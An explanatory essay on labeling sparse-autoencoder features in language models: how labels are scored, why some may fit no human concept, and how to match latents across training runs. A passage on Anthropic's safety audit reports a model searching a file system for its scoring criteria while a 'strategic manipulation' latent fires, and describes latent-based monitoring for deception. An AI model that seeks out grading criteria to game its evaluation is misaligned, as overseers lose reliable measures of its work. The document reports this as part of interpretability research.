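# Naming model features that no existing human concept fits

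## Features inside language models and how they are labeled today

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its intermediate results are long lists of numbers, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent. They have found patterns in the numbers that recur across inputs. For example, one pattern appears when a text is in Chinese, and another appears when a text mentions positions in American football. Researchers call such a pattern a feature when they treat it as one unit of representation, and they label it with a word or short phrase of ordinary language.

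Some features may not match any human concept. A familiar phrase would then mislead readers, and different researchers would choose different phrases. Food and consumer-product scientists have long had a similar problem with tastes, smells and textures, because everyday language has few words for them and people use those words differently. These scientists use descriptive sensory panels, which are small groups of people who agree on a list of terms, tie each term to reference samples, train on those samples and measure how closely their judgments match. Researchers could use the same steps to name model features.

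### From activations to latents

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a fixed-length list of numbers called activations. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a technical report from the developers of the Qwen models, lists 36 layers for Qwen3-8B, with 4,096 numbers per token at each layer.

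Researchers first tried to interpret single neurons, the individual units of the network, with little success. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is represented by its own combination of neurons.

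The 4,096 numbers for a token mark a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A feature is a combination of neurons, which is a direction in that space, and the point's distance along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, treats this picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some features seem to need more than one dimension, or a curved surface.

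The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of strengths $f_i$, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds $x$ by adding up directions $d_i$ in proportion to those strengths, plus a constant offset $b$. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

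$$\Big\lVert x - \Big(b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i\Big)\Big\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term penalizes total strength, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that penalty counts. Each entry in the resulting dictionary, a direction with its strength on a given token, is called a latent. A latent "fires" on a token when its strength there is above zero.

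A toy case shows what the penalty does. Suppose the activation is $x = (1.2,\ 2.2,\ 0.8)$, with $b = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and the dictionary has five directions: the three axes, $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$. The three axes rebuild $x$ exactly with strengths 1.2, 2.2 and 0.8, for a penalty of 0.42. Strengths of 2 on $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and 1 on $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$ also rebuild it exactly, for a penalty of 0.30. Dropping $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$ would lower the penalty by 0.10 but add 1.0 of error. So training favors the reconstruction with two latents.

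Many current SAEs replace the penalty with a hard limit, keeping only the $k$ largest strengths for each token. The Qwen-Scope SAEs for Qwen3-8B have about 64,000 latents per layer and keep 50 or 100 of them for each token. Google has published a comparable set, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

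Much of the literature uses "latent" and "feature" interchangeably, but the difference matters for naming. A latent is whatever the SAE's training produced, and it may or may not correspond to a unit the model itself uses. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted latents may have no causal effect on the model's behavior, and a second training run can produce a partly different dictionary.

### Writing and scoring a label

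An SAE finds directions and measures their strengths, but it doesn't label them in words. For Qwen3-8B, there are 64,000 latents in each of 36 layers, or more than two million in total. That is too many for people to read through, so language models now write most labels. This practice, called automated interpretability, goes back to a 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2, an older model. Other researchers soon applied the method to SAE latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) scaled it up to millions of latents with an open-source pipeline, whose routine is still the template for this work.

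The pipeline first runs a large body of text (ten million tokens of web text in one case) through the model and the SAE and records where each latent fires. For each latent, it then picks out short excerpts, 32 tokens long in the original version, and marks which tokens the latent fired on and how strongly. A person, or more often a language model, reads the excerpts and writes a phrase for what they have in common.

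The choice of excerpts strongly affects the label. The simplest choice is the top-activating examples, those that activate the latent most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that these tend to yield concise, specific labels that fit the strongest cases but miss much of the rest, while excerpts drawn from the whole range of strengths can yield labels too broad to be informative. Recent work mixes the two. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labeling model up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the range, and limits its answer to one sentence. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a limit of 20 words.

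The next step is to test the label. In detection scoring, a judge, usually another language model, reads the label and a set of fresh excerpts and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in each one. An example from Paulo and colleagues pairs the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position" with three excerpts: one about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski, one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, and one about eligibility for ads. The right answers are yes, no and no. A common summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of firing excerpts the judge accepts and the share of non-firing excerpts it rejects. A judge that accepts 45 of 50 firing excerpts and rejects 40 of 50 non-firing ones scores (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, where guessing would give 0.5.

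That number depends heavily on the silent excerpts. If they are drawn at random from the web, "American football" would probably score about as well as "tight end", because hardly any of them concern football. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder negatives, which are excerpts where the latent is silent but one with a similar direction fires. It also has two language models from different developers write labels and judge each other's. This tests whether a label works for a reader other than its writer, which is one requirement of a shared vocabulary. The test doesn't show whether the two models would have chosen the same phrase, or whether that phrase would fit a dozen other latents equally well.

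A good score may not reflect the label at all. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing, a variant in which the judge sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores latents with their labels and scores, though Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code. Neuronpedia's stored excerpts nearly always place the strongest firing at the center, so a rule can ignore the label and answer "yes" whenever the center token is marked. On 500 latents, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label. In the few items where the shortcut and the right answer disagreed, the judges rarely followed the shortcut. They were therefore probably not relying on it, but their scores alone could not have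 shown this.

Chen's remedy is to report every score beside the best rule that ignores the label, and to repeat the test with shuffled labels. In one test on excerpts without the centering cue, a scoring model predicted how strongly a latent fires. Its predictions correlated with the actual values at 0.331 when it had the latent's real label and at 0.013 when it had another latent's label. The labels therefore carry information, but a correlation of 0.331 leaves much of the latent's behavior unexplained.

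### What makes a latent fire, and what it makes the model do

Researchers examine the texts that activate a latent, and they also intervene on the latent to see how the model's output changes. Steering strengthens the feature by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations while the model is writing, or weakens it by subtracting one. Ablation removes the latent's contribution altogether.

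The text that activates a feature and the words the feature promotes can suggest different labels. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) show a feature that fires on phrases about bidding contests and commercial rivalry. A label based on those phrases is "bidding and offers within a competitive context". But the feature makes "war", "wars" and their equivalents in other languages more likely, so a label based on its outputs would be "war". Together, the two kinds of evidence suggest that the feature promotes talk of war in commercial and social settings, as in "bidding war", "trade war" or "culture war", which a reader would not infer from either label alone.

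Features can be described by what activates them (input-side) or by what they promote (output-side). Gur-Arieh and colleagues produced output-side descriptions in two ways. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn activations into word scores, then takes the highest- and lowest-scoring words. The second amplifies the feature on a few random texts and records which words' scores rise or fall most. To test a description, they generated three sets of texts, one with the feature amplified and two with random other features amplified, and had a language model pick the set that matched the description. Output-side descriptions usually did better on this test, and input-side descriptions usually did better on a separate test of when the feature activates, often by wide margins. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

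The bidding example is not unusual. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 215 features of Gemma-2-2B that had well-supported descriptions of both what activates them and what they promote. They judged that the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features. Most of these pairs were still visibly related. For example, one feature fires on tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. For others, the evidence could not establish a connection, as with a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The exact percentage deserves some caution because it comes from one small model and rests on judgments of sameness that a language model helped to make.

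A label that passes a steering test at one strength may fail at another. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent in a small Qwen model that had been labeled "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a statement that one is only an AI, based on its top-activating examples. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. If the label was right, amplifying the latent should have kept the disclaimers frequent, but it made the model write like a contemplative philosopher, sometimes incoherently, and at the strongest setting the disclaimers disappeared.

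### Who relies on the labels

Developers use labeled latents to find and repair faults. In one *Qwen-Scope* case, a model answering an English prompt switched to Chinese. Its developers ranked the latents active in the faulty answer and found a Chinese-language one near the top. Suppressing it removed the Chinese text. Developers also use latents to classify toxic text, to compare what different benchmarks test, and to generate training examples from feature descriptions. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* shows labels to people who want to know why a detector has flagged a text as machine-written.

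The choice of label has higher stakes in safety auditing. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic describes a search through transcripts from the model's training. The company listed worrying concepts, such as deception and unsafe behavior, and found SAE latents that corresponded to them. It then flagged any transcript on which one of these latents fired unusually strongly, and staff reviewed the most concerning groups of transcripts. In one flagged transcript, the model searches a file system for the criteria for scoring its work while a latent labeled "strategic manipulation" fires. A reader who knew only the latent's number might think the model was being thorough and looking for the specification, so the label is much of the reason the episode looks like a warning sign.

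Anthropic checked some of its findings by steering, with mixed results. Latents related to transgressive actions made such actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently by making the transgression more salient. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) recommends separate causal checks for monitoring and for steering, because it found five cases where a latent passed one check by a wide margin and scored exactly zero on the other. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, treats its labels as "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names.

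Anthropic's list also shows why the current routine is likely to miss features that no existing word describes. The search began mostly with concepts that people already had words for and looked for latents to match, although the company added others that its staff noticed while reading transcripts. Labeling from examples doesn't require starting with a known concept, but the labeling model has to answer in a short phrase of ordinary language and will nearly always find one. Paulo and colleagues expect latents that resist simple explanation to get poor scores. But a poor score could equally mean that the model labeled the latent badly or that the latent tracks nothing coherent, so a poor score alone isn't enough to identify a regular pattern for which English has no phrase.

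Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct and reusable unit of information that "need not admit a natural human description", and they call the study of concepts without such a description underexplored. Labeling a feature in human words means claiming that the model makes roughly the same distinction people do. Training on human writing makes this likely for many features, but neither training a model to predict the next token nor reconstructing its activations from a few directions guarantees it.

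## What it means that no human concept fits a feature

Researchers have suspected since the start of automated labeling that people have no words for what some units inside a model represent. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons, suggests that a short explanation might fail because a neuron mixes many concepts, or because it represents one concept that people don't understand or have no word for.

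### What a fit requires

A feature divides inputs into those that activate it and those that don't. A concept also divides inputs. For example, some texts mention coffee and others don't. The concept fits the feature if the two divisions nearly coincide and the model uses the feature to process the concept. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests both conditions. A neuron labeled with a concept should fire on all texts that refer to the concept and no others, and changing the neuron's activity should change how the model handles the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations of neurons had high error rates.

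Exact agreement is rare, so researchers measure how close a concept comes. Precision is the share of the feature's inputs that fall under the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's inputs that activate the feature. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 100 words in a test begin with b, and a latent fires on 90 of them and on 110 other words. Recall is 0.9, precision is 90/200 = 0.45, and F1 is 0.6. "Begins with b" is a poor description of the latent, despite the high recall, because more than half of the words it fires on begin with other letters. Anyone who claims that no concept fits a latent has to choose how high F1 must be for a concept to fit, and state that threshold.

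The phrase "human concept" also needs defining. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that concepts vary across cultures and languages, so no single list includes them all. People can also have a concept without having a word for it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, give the example of Russian, which has separate words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). English speakers lack the two words but can see and describe the difference.

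The claim that no human concept fits a feature has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that nobody yet has a single concept that divides inputs where the feature does. The stronger version is that people couldn't describe that division briefly enough to be useful, even by combining concepts they already have. The weaker version is enough to justify a new term, and if only that version is true, people might still be able to learn the concept from examples.

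### Five reasons a label can fail

A bad label can have at least five causes, and only one of them supports the stronger claim.

Sometimes people have the concept and lack only a single word for it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two latents in Gemma-2-2B, one that fires on forms of "add" and their translations and another that fires on verbs of arranging and sorting. Both fire on verbs meaning add, insert, attach, remove or delete, and a short written rule picked out these shared tokens with an F1 of 0.94. English has no everyday word for that group, but the idea is easy to understand. A forum post, *Could LLMs help generate new concepts in human language*, similarly describes GPT-2 latents that were coherent but matched no exact word in any language the writer spoke. A phrase is enough in such cases,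 although a shorter name might be handy.

A label can also be close but wrong. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes a neuron that researchers had identified with horse racing. When others generated new contexts for it, they found that it responded to racing in general. The first label was too narrow, and the ordinary English word "racing" fit better.

Other features may take a long list of conditions to describe. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the latent that best covers the letter b fires on most words that begin with b. It also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", where the b comes later, but not on many Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber". A person could list these conditions and keep adding more. Each condition is familiar, but nobody has a concept that joins them, so only the weaker claim holds.

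The case that would support the stronger claim is a feature that no workable description captures. Pierucci and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical feature that fires on five things:

- a deceptive promise in a dialogue
- a deceptive cadence in music, where the chords prepare an ending and then go elsewhere
- an exception that changes how a legal rule is read
- a late branch that changes the result of a computer program
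- a picture in which the object that first stands out proves to be part of the background

One proposed feature responds to cases where something creates an expectation and then overturns it, so "revised expectation" is a natural name for it. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the model might be tracking something more exact, which "expectation violation" only approximates. Nobody has found this feature in a model, and its description doesn't settle whether the approximation fails because no existing concept fits or just because the wording isn't careful enough.

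Finally, there may be no single unit to name. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual reading is that the neuron mixes two concepts. Zhang and colleagues add that "mixed" is relative to human vocabulary, since what looks like two concepts to a person could be one in the model. A better test is whether the rest of the network ever uses cat faces and car fronts as one category, since looking harder at the pictures won't settle the question. If other neurons always separate the two before anything depends on the difference, the neuron is shared by two concepts and needs no name of its own.

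A latent may come from a model that has learned nothing. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models after replacing the models' learned weights with random numbers. In many settings, the labels for these latents scored about as well as the labels for latents from the trained models. When the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token, the scores fell to near chance, so the test could detect a total lack of structure. The latents from the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. Neither a good label nor a bad one therefore proves that the model learned the feature.

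These five causes make raw failure rates hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a rule of up to 20 words for randomly chosen latents. It produced a rule for 79% of them, but only 26% reached the pass mark of 0.75 balanced accuracy on new tokens. Some of the other 74% may need 40 words instead of 20, some may be mixtures, and the labeling model may have missed the pattern in others, so the failures don't show that these latents represent concepts foreign to people. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* also reports that many latents fired with no clear pattern and that the developers had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

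### Two measured near misses

The first-letter experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a useful test because the human concept is simple. They recorded activations after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for the 168,964 tokens in its vocabulary that contain only English letters. Each token followed two example lines that named the first letters of other words. The researchers then searched each of 36 SAEs for a latent matching each of the 26 letters, giving 936 SAE-letter pairs. For each pair, they chose the most specific latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with the letter. The latent counted as a match if at least 70% of the tokens it fired on began with that letter.

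Only 5% of the pairs matched. In 55%, the latent covered the letter and many other tokens, but no other whole letter. These latents typically fired on 97% of the tokens that begin with the letter, but they fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as begin with it, so only about a third of the tokens they fired on began with the letter. In most of the remaining pairs, the latent also covered another letter, or no suitable latent existed. Choosing the latent with the best F1 for each letter, rather than the most specific one, still gave a 5% match rate.

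The extra tokens followed a pattern. A letter's latent fired on 25% to 90% of tokens with the letter in second place but not first, and on 3% to 27% of tokens with it in neither place. Zhang and colleagues summarize the latent's concept as roughly "the letter near the start", but even that is a loose fit. They tried four simple descriptions, such as "contains the letter", and rules written by a language model, and all reached an F1 of only 0.55 to 0.65 against the whole vocabulary. One rule for b had scored 0.93 on a held-out sample, but the samples held a fixed number of tokens of each kind rather than the true proportions, which made broad rules look better than they were.

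The result is good evidence that latents often come close to human concepts without matching them, but it is weaker evidence about the model. A simple classifier trained on the same activations recovered the first letter with 95.8% accuracy, so Gemma does represent the ordinary concept, even though the SAE didn't give it its own latent. The odd category "b near the start" may therefore come from how the SAE divides the activations. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points to a similar problem with groups of latents. It made controlled changes to the meaning of a text and found that the change in the set of active latents did not match the conceptual change for a human reader.

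The other near miss has a simpler explanation. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines a latent in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 that a language model had labeled "references to coffee". The latent fires on the token "coff", so it fires on both "coffee shop" and "coffin". The researchers gave the model the opening "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", which it normally continued with "coffin". When they suppressed the latent, the model used other words, such as "casket". These kept the meaning but not the spelling, as one would expect if the latent represents a string of letters.

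The first coffee latent was mislabeled, but it still fits a concept people already have, words containing "coff". Ronge and colleagues found the same pattern in a latent labeled with the word "Morocco", which fires on "mor" inside other words. A latent labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fires on exposure in photography. A different coffee latent, in layer 18, behaved as labeled. It fired on "espresso", worked in German and Japanese text, and made the model write about coffee when amplified. These examples were chosen, so they don't show how common such errors are, but they show how easily a mislabeled latent could seem to represent a strange concept if nobody checked whether it was responding to spelling.

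### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, make the best-known case that interpretability needs new words. They describe two overlapping sets of concepts, those of machines (M) and those of humans (H). The overlap holds shared concepts, H − M holds those that only people have, and M − H those that only machines have. They expect careful inspection to reveal differences even in the overlap. They assume this mismatch and do not try to prove it, but they give examples. One is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts and may have rested on a pattern that people had not thought of. Another is a set of chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that grandmasters were able to learn.

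If no human concept fits some of a model's features, understanding the model is partly a problem of communication, and Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words would help to solve it. A useful word has a middle level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" is too general to be informative. People can also combine a new word with the rest of the language, which they can't do with an entry in a list of neurons.

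Hewitt and colleagues also argue that a new word guards against seeing human concepts where there are none. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017. Hewitt and colleagues say its activity correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of sentences in a standard test set. They grant that "sentiment" is not a bad label at first glance, but they would add a subscript M as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out.

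The subscript is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that the model's concept differs from the human one. A correlation with sentiment could reflect a noisy version of the human concept, a near match such as "words that reviewers use when recommending something", or a distinction people don't make. Hewitt and colleagues don't test which it is. Readers also need some way to learn how the subscripted word differs from the ordinary one, or they will probably read it as plain "sentiment".

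### Objections to needing new words

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that the gap between M and H will close by itself. They point out that models still react sharply to small, meaningless changes in a prompt, which nobody can explain, and they argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap. Others expect it to close because the overlap between M and H seems to grow with scale, as models that once struggled to write a coherent paragraph now write poetry and code.

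The point about prompts shows that people can't predict some behavior, but not that a concept lies behind it. The point about superhuman systems is stronger, but a system can also outperform people by applying familiar concepts more accurately. Barez and colleagues warn that understanding may fall further behind capability as models scale. That gap is in knowledge of mechanisms, and familiar concepts might still fill it.

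There is also evidence that model and human concepts overlap. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' internal representations of concepts align with human ones better than older word embeddings do, and that they reflect hierarchies such as "animal" and "dog". *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses a thought experiment about aliens who learn to produce language by reading all the text ever written, and doubts that their brains would be too different to teach us anything about human ones. The objection gives a reason to expect fewer features without a human concept, though not to expect none, and neither side has measured the share of such features in models of different sizes.

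A more damaging objection is that existing words suffice, since people often extend their knowledge with a longer description instead of a new word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may be possible for any concept, but reply that it could be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", a speaker would have to describe the idea every time and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

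That is a good argument for short names, but accepting it means giving up the stronger claim, because people can already understand a concept they can spell out. It also applies as much to the add-and-delete verbs as to anything foreign. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, that a new term is justified where existing concepts leave an important distinction unresolved. By that rule, the "coff" latent needs a corrected label but no new word. The revised-expectation feature would need a new word only if "revised expectation" left out something that mattered to the model's behavior.

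Others think that vocabulary is a side issue and that researchers need a complete map of the model's features and circuits, the connected parts that carry out a computation. Hewitt and colleagues answer that such a map would be too large to use, and that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* without understanding the worm. The comparison is a little unfair, because a wiring diagram doesn't record what the neurons do, whereas researchers can record every activation in a language model and change any of them. But two people with a map of millions of numbered parts would still have no common way to talk about what one part tracks. The map may nevertheless be the only way to find out whether there is a unit to name.

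### Xeno-representations and the counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues defend the stronger claim. They let M stand for the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. What remains is

$$X = M \setminus H,$$

and they call its members xeno-representations. H is narrower here than in Hewitt and colleagues' picture, since it leaves out human concepts that the model lacks. Nor is novelty enough for membership in X. A mermaid is a new combination of woman and fish, and people understand it because they understand the parts. A research idea that no scientist would have thought of, but that scientists can follow once they read it, doesn't qualify either.

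Their formal argument compares the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of internal states a model could be in at some layer. A property is any subset of $\mathcal{Z}$, such as the states in which the model is processing French. A description is a finite string of symbols, and all finite strings fit in a single list, $d_1, d_2, d_3, \ldots$, starting with the shortest. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is infinite, it contains an endless sequence of different states, $z_1, z_2, z_3, \ldots$. Let $P$ be a property that contains each $z_n$ exactly when $d_n$ doesn't apply to it. $P$ differs from every described property in at least one state, so no description in the list describes $P$. This is a version of Georg Cantor's proof that a set always has more subsets than members.

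A real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has finitely many states and, as Pierucci and colleagues concede, the strict result no longer holds. With $N$ states there are $2^N$ properties, and one could in principle describe any of them by listing its states, but the description may be too long to be practical. A layer with 4,096 activations at 16 bits each has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible bit patterns, and describing an arbitrary property would require a yes or no for each one.

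Even in its infinite form, the argument shows only that undescribable properties are possible. Nearly all of the properties it counts are arbitrary collections of states that no model would have any use for. The same argument applies to the positions of a pendulum, which doesn't use concepts at all. Pierucci and colleagues therefore distinguish a property from a representation, which has to track some regularity across contexts and play a reproducible part in the computation. They say it is an empirical question whether any trained model has representations that people can't describe.

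The argument from counting strings of symbols also doesn't apply to the objects that researchers want to name. Every latent in an SAE already has an exact finite description, because the SAE's weights and its rule for choosing active latents determine when the latent fires. But that description contains a great many numbers, and a reader can't learn from it what the latent means. A strange feature would be hard to name because people couldn't connect it to anything they understand, even though it is precisely defined.

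Their account of how researchers search is more persuasive. Most methods, like Anthropic's search for worrying concepts, start from human concepts, and researchers usually judge the other methods by whether their results get readable labels. So familiar concepts would dominate the published findings whether or not X was large. This explains why nobody would have noticed xeno-representations, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

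Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for a candidate. First, researchers must be able to identify the internal structure reproducibly across a defined set of contexts. Second, intervening on it must change the model's computation or behavior. Third, the available interpretation methods must give a weak or unstable account of the structure even though the structure itself is stable. Researchers can establish the first two before they know what the feature means, because they can identify a feature without interpreting it. The third criterion is the weakest, because almost any feature would meet it if the labeling model were poor. The coffee latent, for example, might have met it until somebody tested the word "coffin".

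### Evidence that no concept fits

A claim that no human concept fits a feature requires evidence that the feature is real and that there was a serious search for descriptions, along with an account of what the best description leaves out.

If the feature is real, it should recur when researchers extract features in different ways, and changing it should have specific effects that are larger than those of random directions of the same size. Comparing the model with one that has random weights, as Heap and colleagues did, would help to rule out patterns that come from the text alone.

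The search should then test human concepts fairly. Several people should write descriptions independently, including speakers of different languages and specialists in whatever the examples concern. For the revised-expectation feature, the specialists should include at least a musician, a lawyer and a programmer. Each person should see the feature's effects on output as well as the texts that activate it, and should be allowed to write a whole paragraph. Descriptions should be scored on inputs in their natural proportions, with a separate test on difficult negatives.

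Researchers could learn more by measuring how the fit changes as descriptions get longer. If a short phrase reaches a high F1, the concept was already familiar. If the score keeps rising as writers add clauses, the feature needs a long list of conditions. If the score levels off well below the required level while the feature stays stable and causally active, the stronger claim becomes a serious possibility. The errors matter as much as the score. Suppose "a later event overturns an earlier expectation" describes two stories equally well, but the feature fires on only one of them, and the model continues the two differently because of it. Many such pairs would show that the model makes a distinction the description misses. If the pairs fell into unrelated groups with separate effects, a mixture would be the better explanation.

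No search can cover every possible description, so researchers should state the limits of their search. For example, they might report that no description of up to 100 words by any of 20 writers exceeded an F1 of 0.7, which another group can try to overturn. Other groups can test the claim "No human concept fits" only if it is shorthand for a statement of that kind.

People might also learn the distinction without being able to state it. Researchers could test this by showing people labeled examples and asking them to sort new ones, including some from fields the labeled examples didn't cover. If they sorted well above chance, and better than people given only the best written description, they would have learned a concept their language had no word for. That would support the weaker claim and count against the idea that the feature is beyond human understanding. Failure would be harder to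 interpret, because the examples or the training might be at fault.

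## When two findings count as the same feature

Two groups can share a name only if both can find the thing it refers to. Suppose a group in Tokyo names a latent in its SAE, and a group in Paris trains its own SAE on the same model. The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so latent 4,071 in the Paris SAE is usually unrelated to latent 4,071 in the Tokyo SAE. The Paris group has to work out which of its latents, if any, should get the name.

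### Why training runs disagree

Training an SAE starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed, and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the SAE's error. Many sets of weights can't be improved by any small step, and different seeds lead to different ones. Two SAEs can therefore rebuild the same activations about equally well from partly different latents.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) measured how much SAEs differ when only the random seed changes. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They use "latent" for a unit of one particular SAE and "feature" for something that several SAEs can share. By their test, which required close agreement in both the encoder and the decoder, the two SAEs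 shared only 42% of their features. For larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as they added seeds. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents had good labels. One, labeled as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a detection score of 0.865, yet its assigned partner in the other SAE pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. Latents that recurred in more runs scored better on average, but a good score did not guarantee that another run would contain the same latent.

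The overlap also depends on the SAE's settings. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell as they added latents or let more of them fire per token, and rose with longer training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of three limits on how many latents could fire per token. At a limit of 64, 64% of latents had a match in both other runs. The share was 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. They warn that giving every run its data in the same order, as both studies did, probably makes the runs easier to match. The overlap between Tokyo and Paris, which each use their own data, should therefore be lower.

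### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary matters too. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which a general latent breaks up. In feature splitting, separate latents for topics such as algebra and geometry replace a latent for mathematics. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not activate on "short" and "small" because those words have latents of their own.

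The pressure toward sparsity causes both. Suppose the activation for "short" has a component of 3 along the direction for "starts with S" and a component of 4 along a perpendicular direction for the rest of the word. Two latents, one along each direction, rebuild it with a total strength of 3 + 4 = 7. One latent along the combined direction rebuilds it equally well with a strength of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. A penalty on total strength therefore favors the single latent, and so does a hard limit on the number of active latents, because only one has to be active instead of two.

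Jin and colleagues reduced both effects by adding a penalty that discourages an SAE from spreading one concept over several latents with similar directions. Without such a remedy, a latent named in a small SAE may have no single counterpart in a large one. The Paris group might find six latents where the Tokyo group named one, even if neither made a mistake.

### Three tests of sameness

The simplest test compares decoder directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most of these studies require a cosine of at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so chance matches rarely reach this threshold. When Lim and colleagues rotated one of their dictionaries at random, no pair reached 0.7. Lower values need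 more care, because the best match among thousands of random candidates will score above zero. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore compares every score with that of random dictionaries, and reports cases where reconstruction appeared to have converged but the decoder directions agreed barely more than they would by chance.

The cosine similarity between two matched latents also predicts how similar their labels are. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' labels from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for pairs with cosine similarities near 0.1 and 8.3 for pairs above 0.58.

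Cosine similarity measures how close two latents are, but researchers still have to choose which two to compare. If they match each latent to its nearest neighbor in the other SAE, several may be matched to the same one. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A1 has cosines of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.3 with B2. Both A latents are nearest to B1, but the algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because that pairing totals 1.65 and the other totals 1.2. In practice, the two methods nearly always produce the same matches.

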